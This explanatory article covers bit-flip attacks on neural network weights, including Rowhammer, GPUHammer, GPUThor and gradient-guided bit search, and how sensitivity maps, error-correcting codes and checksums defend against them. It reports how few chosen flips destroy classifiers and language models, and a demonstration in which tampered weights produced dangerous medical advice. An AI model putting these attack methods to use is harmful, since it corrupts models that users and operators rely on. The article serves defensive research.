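# Using attackers' weight-sensitivity maps to decide which parts of a neural network to protect

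## What happens when a few stored bits of a model change?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Each time someone uses the network, the computer reads the weights from memory and combines them with the input, layer by layer, to produce an answer. An image classifier may have tens of millions of weights, and a large language model has billions. The computer stores each weight as a short row of bits, and bits in memory sometimes change when no program has written to them.

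A bit-flip attack exploits that weakness by changing chosen bits of a model's weights in memory so that the model misbehaves. A model has far more bits than anyone could flip, so the attacker has to choose which ones to target. A sensitivity score estimates how much the model's behaviour worsens if a given weight, bit or layer changes, and the ranked scores of a whole model make up its sensitivity map. The model's owner can compute the same map, and a growing body of research uses it for defence, on the reasoning that the weights an attacker most wants to hit are the ones most worth protecting.

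### Loss and gradient

Engineers measure how badly a network is doing with a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right ones on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a small change $\Delta w$ in one weight,

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w .$$

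If the gradient for a weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training uses gradients to lower the loss, but an attacker can use them to raise it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every weight, so estimating these effects takes little computation even for a model with billions of weights. The estimates are straight-line approximations that become less reliable as the change grows, and flipping a bit can change a weight by a very large amount.

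The damage from a bit flip therefore depends on the gradient and on how far the flip moves the weight. That distance depends on how the computer stores numbers as bits.

### How far one bit can move a weight

Many networks in use store their weights as 8-bit integers (INT8). Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it saves memory and energy with little loss of accuracy. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) uses a simple version. Each layer gets one scale, equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 127, and every weight in the layer is divided by that scale and rounded to the nearest integer. If the largest absolute weight in a layer is 0.254, the scale is 0.002, and a weight of 0.074 is stored as 37.

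Computers usually store signed integers in a form called two's complement. The eight bits, from left to right, stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the integer is the sum of the values whose bits are 1. So 37, which is 32 + 4 + 1, becomes 00100101. Engineers call the leftmost bit the sign bit because it is the only one with a negative value.

| What changes | Stored bits | Integer | Weight at a scale of 0.002 |
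|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 00100101 | 37 | 0.074 |
| Lowest bit flips | 00100100 | 36 | 0.072 |
| Sign bit flips | 10100101 | −91 | −0.182 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by hardly more than a rounding error, but flipping the sign bit moves the stored integer by 128, half the range the format can represent, whatever the integer was. In the example layer, a sign-bit flip would move any weight by 0.256. As Rahaman and Bhunia point out, the gradient alone therefore determines which sign-bit flips in a layer do the most damage.

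Floating-point storage, the format in which networks usually train, allows much larger jumps. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a power of two, and 23 mantissa bits that store the digits. The number 0.5 is 1 × 2<sup>−1</sup>. Flipping its top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent and gives 2<sup>127</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the value far less. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a flip in the middle of the mantissa turns 0.15625 into 0.15625828.

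Hong and colleagues then flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. In a typical model, nearly half of the weights had at least one bit that, when flipped, reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. These were mainly exponent bits. When they stored the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier at low precision instead, the share of such weights fell from 50% to between 1% and 2%. An integer format limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, so quantized networks looked fairly safe for a while.

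### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing one row disturbs the charge in nearby rows until some of their bits flip, even though no program has accessed those rows. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) looks back on the 2014 paper that first studied the effect in detail. More than 80% of the memory modules tested for that paper, which came from the three major manufacturers, were vulnerable, and a program with no special privileges could cause the flips. This violates a basic principle of computer security, that one program cannot alter another's data, and it matters most where strangers share a machine, as in cloud computing.

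Rowhammer has become a bigger problem as manufacturers pack memory cells more tightly. Memory makers advertised one generation of chips as free of it, but in 2020 researchers got around the built-in protection. Mutlu concluded in 2023 that nobody had found a fix that was both efficient and completely secure. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) still describes chips as becoming more vulnerable with each step in scaling. It also covers RowPress, a related effect in which a row that stays open for a long time disturbs its neighbours after far fewer accesses. Graphics-card memory is vulnerable too.

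### Random flips and chosen flips

Background radiation and low-voltage operation also flip bits, but at random, so they call for a different kind of protection from flips that an attacker has picked for their effect. Compression by quantization instead shifts nearly every weight slightly (by at most 0.001 in the example layer, compared with 0.256 for a sign-bit flip), and these small shifts can together remove some behaviour the owner wanted to keep.

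Flipping a few chosen bits can do far more damage than flipping many random ones. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with its weights stored in 8-bit form. The test data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from just under 70% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. The larger ResNet-50 needed only 11 chosen flips, so having more weights did not make it safer.

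Their method, progressive bit search, uses gradients to rank bits and repeatedly flips the most damaging one. It has become the standard test attack for defences of quantized networks. Rakin and colleagues simulated the flips, but Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, produced them on real machines with Rowhammer. Within minutes, between 2 and 24 flips reduced each of 12 quantized image and speech networks to roughly chance accuracy. *DeepHammer* also found that a single flip in a quantized weight has no visible effect on accuracy 99% of the time, so the attack has to search for the few that do.

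Finding the most damaging bits with gradients requires the weights, so most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's structure and every weight in it. Rakin and colleagues give this attacker a small batch of sample inputs but no access to the training data or training settings. Rahaman and Bhunia assume a stronger attacker, who can also see any error-correcting code that protects the model. Yao and colleagues justify assuming white-box access by noting that many services run publicly released models and that the weights of private ones can leak through side channels such as a chip's power use. Hong and colleagues also distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended location, from a "blind" one, who cannot control where the flips occur and so gains little from knowing the weights.

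An attacker can also damage a model with less knowledge of it than the white-box assumption grants. Quantized models keep some of their numbers at higher precision, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compares random flips across a whole model with random flips in those numbers alone. Up to 64 flips across the whole model left median accuracy virtually unchanged for most of the ten models tested. When flips were confined to the higher-precision numbers, the six convolutional networks (a design common in image recognition) fell to chance within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and the four language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5%.

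Random faults can also do serious damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a small INT8 language model in which each bit had a 3 in 10,000 probability of being wrong. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but failed badly in 26 of them (5.2%), and a few particular bits could each cause such a failure alone. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes hiding error-correction data inside the weights, tested higher random error rates, up to several percent, and unprotected language models collapsed at every rate tested. In a model with a billion INT8 weights, an error rate of one percent means 80 million flips. The claim that random flips do little is safe for dozens of flips but should not be extended much further.

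### Language models

Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) showed in *GenBFA* that flipping three chosen bits in an 8-bit version of LLaMA3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 67.3% to 0%. Guessing would earn about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Researchers had expected language models to be harder targets than image classifiers because they are far larger and have many redundant parts that could make up for local damage.

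A year later, *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reported that a single flip could be enough. It tested seven models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In 16-bit floating-point form, one flip drove every model below chance on both MMLU and a test of sentiment classification. When the flips could touch only INT8 weights, one was enough in 11 of 14 cases. These are the best results of three runs, scored on 100 questions each, so they measure the worst damage a search could find and are a poor guide to a typical attempt. They are still striking because the search considered only flips that left the weight within the range of values already present in its layer, so the collapse did not require an enormous value like 10<sup>38</sup>.

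A bit flip that damages one model can also damage another model built on it. Developers often build vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on top of a published language model. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), single flips selected using only the language model cut the vision-language model's accuracy by at least half in the configurations tested.

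### Error-correcting codes

The classic remedy for changed bits is to store extra bits. The simplest scheme adds one check bit, called a parity bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The integer 37, or 00100101, has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If the sign bit flips, the total becomes odd, and the error can be detected when the byte is read. However, parity cannot show which bit changed, and it misses two flips because they leave the total even.

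An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several check bits, each covering a different, overlapping group of positions. In the code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, four data bits and three check bits form a seven-bit codeword, with the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4 = 6, gives the position to repair.

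A code's correction limit is the number of errors per codeword that it is guaranteed to repair, which is one for this code. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail, as they do when only position 6 flips. The decoder then flips the correct bit at position 6, leaving three wrong bits instead of two. Adding a parity bit over the whole codeword lets the decoder distinguish these cases. After two flips, the overall parity is still even but some of the other checks fail, so the decoder can report an error it is unable to fix. Engineers call such a code SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. It is the usual protection in server memory, typically with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. Stronger codes repair more errors per codeword but need more check bits.

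SECDED suits random faults because they are rare and scattered, so two rarely land in the same codeword. An attacker has no reason to scatter bit flips, and three in one codeword can be decoded as a single error somewhere else. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues cited work in which Rowhammer had got past ECC memory.

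## Why not protect every weight equally?

The obvious defence against bit flips is an error-correcting code over the whole model. It needs no sensitivity map, so errors in the map cannot weaken it, and it leaves no unprotected weights for an attacker to target. If the memory hardware applies the code, it also protects everything else in memory, some of which an attacker could use to take over the machine. Protecting only some of the weights gives up these advantages, so that choice needs a justification.

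The usual justification is overhead. Putting an error-correcting code on every weight uses memory and slows the computer down, and the codes with low enough overhead to use everywhere repair only one error per codeword.

### The price of covering everything

According to Rahaman and Bhunia, protecting every weight with an error-correcting code takes extra memory equal to 12 to 20% of the model's size. SECDED in server memory adds 12.5%, near the bottom of that range. A language model with 70 billion INT8 weights takes up 70 gigabytes, so its check bits would need another 8 to 14 gigabytes.

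A uniform code, which protects every weight equally, would mostly guard weights that hardly matter. Rahaman and Bhunia estimated the damage from flipping the sign bit of each weight in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total damage, the next 8% accounted for most of the rest, and the remaining 91% contributed little. Flipping the most sensitive weight did at least 10,000 times as much damage as flipping the median one.

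These figures support selective protection less strongly than they appear to. If the top 1% of weights account for a fifth of the damage, the rest account for four-fifths, and an attacker who can't alter the top 1% can target the next 8% instead. The figures are also gradient-based estimates for one fairly small classifier.

A better argument for selection is that it makes much stronger codes practical. The selective code that Rahaman and Bhunia assume can repair 12 errors in a 127-bit codeword, but 84 of those bits are check bits. Because the code covers only the upper four bits of each protected weight, protecting 1% of the weights adds check bits equal to about 1% of the model's weight bits. Protecting every weight this way would add 98%, nearly doubling the model's size. Someone who wants to cover everything therefore has to use a weaker code. Whether a weaker code is good enough depends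 on how many bits an attacker can flip in one codeword, and for graphics cards the answer changed in 2026.

### When error correction was enough

Graphics cards (GPUs) do most of the computing for large neural networks and have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate NVIDIA card, the RTX A6000 workstation model. They got eight flips across four banks, which are sections of a memory chip.

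The researchers tried four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and each cut every classifier's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the mantissa and changed almost nothing. The researchers made 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight that was not chosen for its sensitivity, and reported the worst result. With one of the damaging flips, however, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. In this number format, the position of the bit within the weight mattered so much that the attack didn't need a sensitivity map.

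Turning on error correction stopped the attack because the A6000's code repairs single bit flips, but it is usually off on such cards. The check bits sit in a separate region of ordinary memory, so they take up space and the card has to fetch them along with the data. According to *GPUHammer*, error correction uses 6.5% of the card's memory (about 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card), reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%.

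The code needs about half as much extra memory as server memory does, because each byte of check bits covers 16 bytes of data instead of 8. But it still repairs only one error per block, and each block is twice as long.

*GPUHammer* judged this overhead reasonable, and NVIDIA agreed. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company told customers that error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem".

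GPUBreach, a 2026 follow-up to *GPUHammer* from the same Toronto group, attacked page tables, the records of which parts of memory each program may use. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes how an ordinary program on the graphics card could take full control of the host computer. Error correction stopped GPUBreach as well, according to a security bulletin from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers. A code that covered only a model's most sensitive weights would not have stopped it, because the attack changed page tables rather than weights.

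### GPUThor

Error correction stopped these attacks because flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same block. Flips were no longer rare in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026). With error correction off, its attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. At that density, some 16-byte blocks contained two or even three flips.

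The researchers could test error correction on only one card, the A6000 in their own laboratory, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that does not let customers switch it on. The counts below come from four memory banks on each card.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte, correction off | Blocks with two flips, correction off | Blocks with three flips, correction off | Detected but unrepaired errors, correction on | Silent errors, correction on |
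|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 94 | 1 |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* mixed up these results. It reported that the 387 double and two triple flips occurred with error correction on, and that the attack took over the host computer on all four cards with error correction on. Lin and colleagues demonstrated that takeover only on the A6000.

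The silent error is more worrying, and the short Hamming code from the previous section shows how it happens. Suppose the bits at positions 1, 3 and 5 all flip. Check 1 covers all three, while checks 2 and 4 cover one each, so every check covers an odd number of flips and fails. The overall parity fails too, because three is odd. A single flip at position 7 would produce the same pattern, since 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The decoder therefore flips the bit at position 7, which was correct, and leaves four wrong bits. Lin and colleagues saw the same thing on the A6000, which reported a triple flip as a corrected error and changed a fourth bit.

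If two bits in a block flip, the decoder can detect the error but not repair it, so the safe response is to stop using the data. On these workstation cards, that means ending every program on the card, which then stays unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues could force this about once an hour on the A6000, and they estimate once every 20 minutes for the more vulnerable A5000. If each recovery takes about 18 minutes, as one study of cloud systems found, the A6000 would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The card also retires the affected row of memory after each such error. One bank ran out of spare rows within 18 hours, after which the card flagged itself as eligible for replacement.

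Newer server cards handle this better. NVIDIA's documentation describes a containment feature that keeps wrong data from spreading and ends only the affected application. This limits disruption to other users, but it doesn't help with triple flips that the error-correcting code miscorrects as single flips.

Error correction still helped a lot on the A6000. With it off, the researchers counted about 14,000 flips per bank. With it on, several days of attack on four banks produced 94 crashes and one silent error, which affected a block the size of 16 INT8 weights. Yao and colleagues found that most single flips in quantized weights are harmless, so an attacker trying to ruin a model this way would need the silent error to land on a weight that matters. On this evidence, the owner of a quantized model on such a card has less to fear from silently altered weights than from crashes or a takeover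 of the whole machine.

Bit flips are a much greater threat with error correction off, even to models with selective protection. Schemes that protect a small share of the weights usually assume that the attacker can make only a few flips. Attackers can't choose which memory cells are weak, but they have far more flips to choose from on a card with tens of thousands of possible flips per gigabyte than on one with 16.

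### What NVIDIA advises now

NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA still advises customers to switch on error correction, but not to treat it as a complete fix. It advises combining it with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host computer's memory a device can reach. NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each card, and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone will not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

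According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block the takeover of the host or "substantially limit" it. It is safer to rely only on the second claim, because Lin and colleagues' silent error gave them control of the host even with the IOMMU on, though they needed it off when they used detected errors. Monitoring error counts also has gaps, since the A6000's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent error does not cause the card to retire a row.

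Some evidence supports the advice to use data-centre products. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in NVIDIA's large AI processors, or on cards with a newer variant of workstation memory. They still expect the server cards' error-correcting codes to fail against triple flips if someone finds a way to cause them, because those codes are no stronger than SECDED.

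A stronger uniform code would help. Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, a family of codes that can survive the failure of an entire memory chip, but warn that it could take noticeably more memory and bandwidth than the present code. NVIDIA researchers had already looked for better codes in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, which used neutron beams to imitate natural radiation. Their best designs cut the risk of silent errors by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED, but did so by exploiting the patterns in which radiation tends to flip several bits at once. An attacker's flips need not follow those patterns. Lin and colleagues also recommend memory that counts how often a program accesses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows in time to prevent flips, but owners of existing cards would have to buy new hardware to get it.

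Where a card offers error correction, turning it on takes a few percent of memory and speed and protects every weight. It also protects the page tables, which a map of the weights does not cover. Selective protection can then add a stronger code for the weights whose corruption would do the most damage. It makes sense on its own only on devices that have no error correction or cannot spare the memory for it.

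### Checksums

Error-correcting codes need a lot of extra storage because they must identify which bit is wrong. Detecting that something has changed takes far less. A checksum is a short number computed from all the bytes of a file, and a good one almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. The common SHA-256 checksum takes 32 bytes, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. If the checksum no longer matches, the owner can load a clean copy, which also protects every weight equally.

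A computer typically verifies a model file when downloading or loading it, then copies the weights into memory and works from the copy. Rowhammer changes that copy after the check, so the model gives wrong answers even though the file on disk is intact and would pass the check again.

More elaborate startup checks have the same limit. NVIDIA's confidential-computing system, which is meant to protect a model even from the operator of the machine, verifies signed evidence about the hardware and software before it releases secrets such as the key to an encrypted model. NVIDIA describes this verification as typically a one-time event at startup, so it does not slow down later requests, but it also cannot detect a weight that changes an hour later.

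An owner could recompute the checksum over the weights in memory every few minutes. Each check would have to read the entire model, using memory bandwidth the model needs to run, and a change made just after one check would affect every answer until the next. Checking more often shortens that gap but uses more of that bandwidth, so here too the owner has a reason to concentrate on the weights that matter most.

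### An attacker who can write to memory

All of these attacks start from flips that the attacker can only partly control. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what an attacker without this limit could do. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the work, done with NVIDIA, showed how someone who compromises the machine running a model could affect the model's reasoning without normal security tools detecting it.

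In one demonstration, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. 何 (2026) reported in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. Bad medical advice in fluent sentences may go unnoticed, unlike the collapse to chance accuracy that most bit-flip research measures.

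Attackers can reach a running model through many components. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) lists the software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors that control the model, and identifies the host machine as the easiest target. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between the model that passed verification and the one answering questions. Eclypsium sells products for securing this kind of infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but two independent hardware-security experts reportedly endorsed the findings.

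Error-correcting codes, however strong, offer no protection against an attacker who can write to memory freely. Memory computes new check bits whenever a program writes data, so a weight the attacker overwrites this way passes the check. The attacker could also rewrite the check bits of a code that covers only selected weights. A sensitivity map is also little help in predicting where the damage will be, because its ranking matters only when the attacker can flip only a few bits, and this attacker can change a million unimportant weights as easily as ten important ones.

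NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. This doesn't contradict Eclypsium's demonstration, which shows what an attacker can do after gaining access. But GPUBreach and GPUThor got past memory-access protections by flipping bits in page tables. An attacker who can flip only a few bits can therefore gain the ability to rewrite the whole model without first changing any sensitive weight.

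## How are the most damaging weights found, and do different methods agree?

Selective protection works only if the owner picks the right weights. The surest way to find them would be to flip each bit in turn and measure the damage. At a tenth of a second per test, this would take three and a half months for the 93 million bits of an 8-bit ResNet-18, and about 200 years for the 64 billion bits of an eight-billion-weight language model. Researchers therefore use a score to estimate the damage, and sometimes flip real bits to check the estimate.

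The methods agree that a flip in a few weights does far more harm than a flip in the rest. They often disagree about which weights those are, and the most damaging weights also change with the number format, the data and the attacker's goal. In the table, $g$ is a weight's gradient, $w$ is its value and $\Delta$ is how much a flip changes that value.

| Score | How to compute it | What it needs |
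|---|---|---|
| Gradient times flip size | $\lvert g\rvert \times \Delta$ | Sample data, a backward pass, the storage format |
| Gradient times weight | $\lvert g \times w\rvert$ | An input and a backward pass |
| Magnitude | $\lvert w\rvert$ | The weights alone |
| Test flips | Accuracy lost when random bits in one layer flip | Labelled data, repeated tests of every layer |

### Gradient times flip size

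Rahaman and Bhunia estimate the damage from a sign-bit flip in an INT8 weight by multiplying the gradient by the size of the step:

$$d = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \times \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 128 \times \text{scale}.$$

In a layer with a scale of 0.01, the step is 1.28 for every weight. A weight with a gradient of 0.02 gets a score of 0.0256, so flipping its sign bit should raise the loss by about that much. A weight with a gradient of 0.000002 gets a score of 0.00000256, which is 10,000 times smaller.

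The step differs between layers because the scale depends on each layer's largest weight. In the example layer from the first section, the largest weight was 0.254 and the step was 0.256. If that layer also contained a single weight of 1.27, the step would be 1.28, so every sign-bit flip in the layer would move its weight five times as far and every score would be five times as high.

Rahaman and Bhunia measure how much outliers increase a layer's step size by dividing the layer's largest absolute weight by the value that 99% of its weights stay below. In their ResNet-18, the first layer has the lowest ratio of any layer, 1.7, so outliers explain little of its high scores. Its gradients are large because every input passes through it.

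The map depends on how the weights are stored. In the same network, the top 1% of weights account for about a fifth of the estimated damage, but they accounted for only 8 to 9% when Rahaman and Bhunia ranked the weights by gradient alone. An owner who changes how the network is stored, for example by using a separate scale for each channel of a layer, therefore needs a new map.

The formula also covers the other bits of a weight. Flipping the second-highest bit moves the weight half as far as flipping the highest, flipping the third moves it a quarter as far, and so on. By this estimate, the upper four bits account for 94% of the damage that flipping a weight's eight bits can do, which is why selective codes tend to cover only the upper bits.

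### Magnitude, and gradient times weight

In floating-point storage, flipping the sign bit turns $w$ into $-w$ and so moves the weight by twice its own size. Large weights move furthest, which suggests ranking weights by size and skipping the gradients. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tried this on 48 ImageNet classifiers. Their justification adds a second term to the straight-line estimate:

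$$\Delta L \approx g\,\Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(\Delta w)^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight moves. Training pushes the average gradient towards zero, which leaves mainly the curvature term. For a sign flip, $\Delta w = -2w$, so the damage is about $2hw^2$. If all the weights in a layer have roughly the same curvature, the largest ones do the most damage.

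That assumption doesn't cover comparisons between layers, where ranking weights by magnitude can fail badly. ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, has its largest weights in late layers, and it lost 0.39% of its accuracy when the signs of its five largest weights were flipped. When Galil and colleagues chose the largest weight from the first ten layers only, flipping that one sign reduced accuracy by 93.9%. They adopted this restriction for all their image classifiers, and two flips were then enough to destroy MobileNet-V2.

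Targeting early layers does not do the most damage in every language model. In Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by only 2.3%, while 14 flips chosen from all layers reduced it to zero. In the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, two flips in early layers did as much damage as seven chosen from all layers.

Multiplying the gradient by the weight makes the score depend on the data again. Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight changes it by $2\lvert w\rvert$, so the linear estimate of the damage is $\lvert g\rvert \times 2\lvert w\rvert$. Gradient times weight is therefore Rahaman and Bhunia's score adapted to another number format. Galil and colleagues summed magnitude, this product and a rough curvature estimate, using gradients from a single random input. On ResNet-50, the single flip ranked highest by magnitude removed 6.6% of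 the accuracy, and the one ranked highest by the combined score removed 99.4%.

In INT8 storage, every sign-bit flip in a layer changes the weight by the same amount, so neither magnitude nor gradient times weight estimates the damage directly, though both can still work. Galil and colleagues also found damaging weights in 8-bit classifiers by ranking them by magnitude, perhaps largely because they searched only early layers. *SANAI*, from the same University of Florida group as Rahaman and Bhunia's paper, ranks the weight matrices of INT8 language models by the sum of gradient times weight.

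### Test flips in one layer at a time

For image classifiers *SANAI* skips the estimate and measures. It flips a random 2% of the bits in one layer, leaves the other layers alone, and records how far accuracy falls:

$$S_{\text{layer}} = A_{\text{clean}} - \text{average } A_{\text{after flips in that layer}} .$$

The method then protects layers in order, starting with the most fragile, until it reaches the share of weights the owner is willing to cover. Protecting the largest image classifier tested took a few minutes, most of it spent on the probes. The method measures the effect of real flips, so it needs no gradients or linear approximation.

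The resulting map is coarse because it scores whole layers and measures the average effect of many random flips rather than the worst effect of one. If a layer contains a single fatal bit, a 2% probe flips that bit in only one trial out of 50, so the layer can look safe. The number of flips also grows with the size of the layer. In the CIFAR version of ResNet-18, a 2% probe flips about 280 bits in the first layer and about 380,000 in each of the largest late layers. *SANAI* nevertheless found that, in every network it studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile and the large late layers were robust.

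A tougher test supports that pattern, at least for random faults. *SANAI*'s standard tests put errors only in the protected layers, so they don't test whether the other layers are safe. One additional ResNet-18 experiment applied the same 6% bit error rate to the layers that store the check bits. With 19% of the weights protected, the network's accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 95.1% without errors.

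### How concentrated is the damage?

Rahaman and Bhunia calculated the share of estimated damage that came from the top 1% of weights in nine image classifiers. They used three network designs and three image collections. One of the collections, CIFAR-100, has small images in 100 categories.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.5% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
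| VGG-16 | 28.3% | 18.3% | 26.0% |

If damage were spread evenly across the weights, every figure would be 1%. The top weights therefore matter 9 to 28 times as much as an average weight, but even in the most concentrated network they account for less than a third of the total damage. Damage is more concentrated in the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which the paper uses for most of its detailed results, than in six of the other eight networks.

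Random bit flips can show how concentrated the damaging bits are without any sensitivity score. *Rotated Robustness* ran 500 trials, each flipping about 200,000 of the model's roughly 680 million bits, and 26 ended in severe failure. If a single bit caused each failure, the model has around 180 such bits. This estimate is rough because some failures may have needed several flips together, but it suggests that far fewer than 1% of bits can ruin a model alone.

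Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) report in *ObfusBFA* that less than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable, consistent with that estimate. Image classifiers vary more than such figures suggest. Galil and colleagues found that many of their 48 models withstood 100,000 random sign flips, but 16 particularly vulnerable ones lost at least half their accuracy.

Shares of total damage also assume that the effects of separate flips add up, and they don't always. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image to detect features such as edges. If two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in one kernel multiply the pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$, flipping both signs changes the kernel's output by

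$$-2\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2).$$

The most damaging single flips don't necessarily form the most damaging combination, because flips in the same kernel can partly cancel. An edge detector typically has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, while neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so flipping one weight on each side changes the output in opposite directions. In MobileNetV3-Large, Galil and colleagues removed 81% of the accuracy with two flips. A third flip in the same kernel reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%.

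### Magnitude against gradients

An attacker may rank weights differently from the defender. *SANAI* tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with ten sign flips from an attack called AttentionBreaker. All ten flips were in one small attention matrix, which helps the model combine information from different words. They cut the model's MMLU score from 45.6% to 25.8%, roughly chance level.

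Ranking matrices by total magnitude selected 32 large ones for protection, holding 39% of the weights. They contained none of the ten attacked weights, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection. Ranking by gradient times weight selected 118 smaller matrices with the same total size, and these contained all ten attacked weights. Even when the owner could protect only 10% of the weights, the gradient ranking included the attacked matrix, and error correction restored the model exactly.

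Two details weaken this result as evidence for using gradients. First, *SANAI* summed magnitudes over each matrix, and a sum over millions of weights is large even if each weight is small. The result therefore counts against magnitude totals more than against ranking individual weights by size. Second, the attack and the defence were similar. AttentionBreaker scores weights by an equal mix of gradient and magnitude, and in this test both it and the defender's ranking used four MMLU prompts. An attacker using different text might have chosen weights that the defender's gradients rated lower.

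The gradient ranking also missed a target in a larger model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack concentrated on one matrix in the second layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights. A ranking that matched the attack would have put this matrix near the top, but the gradient ranking left it out even when the protected set covered 20% of the model. Ten flips cut the MMLU score from 71.0% to 27.0%. The set included the matrix only at 30% coverage. *SANAI* attributes the problem to coverage, since recovery was exact once the matrix was included. The ranking is equally at fault, because an owner who could protect only 20% of the model would have protected the wrong matrices.

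Selecting weights by magnitude worked better in image classifiers. Galil and colleagues used their magnitude-based method to choose which weights to protect, then attacked the networks with the gradient-guided progressive bit search. They averaged the loss of accuracy over attacks with one to ten bit flips.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
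| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

In three of the four networks, the two methods agreed closely enough that protecting the weights found by one defended against the other. According to the paper's text, protecting 1% defeated the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. The test also stopped at ten flips, so it doesn't show what an attacker using more flips would find outside the protected set.

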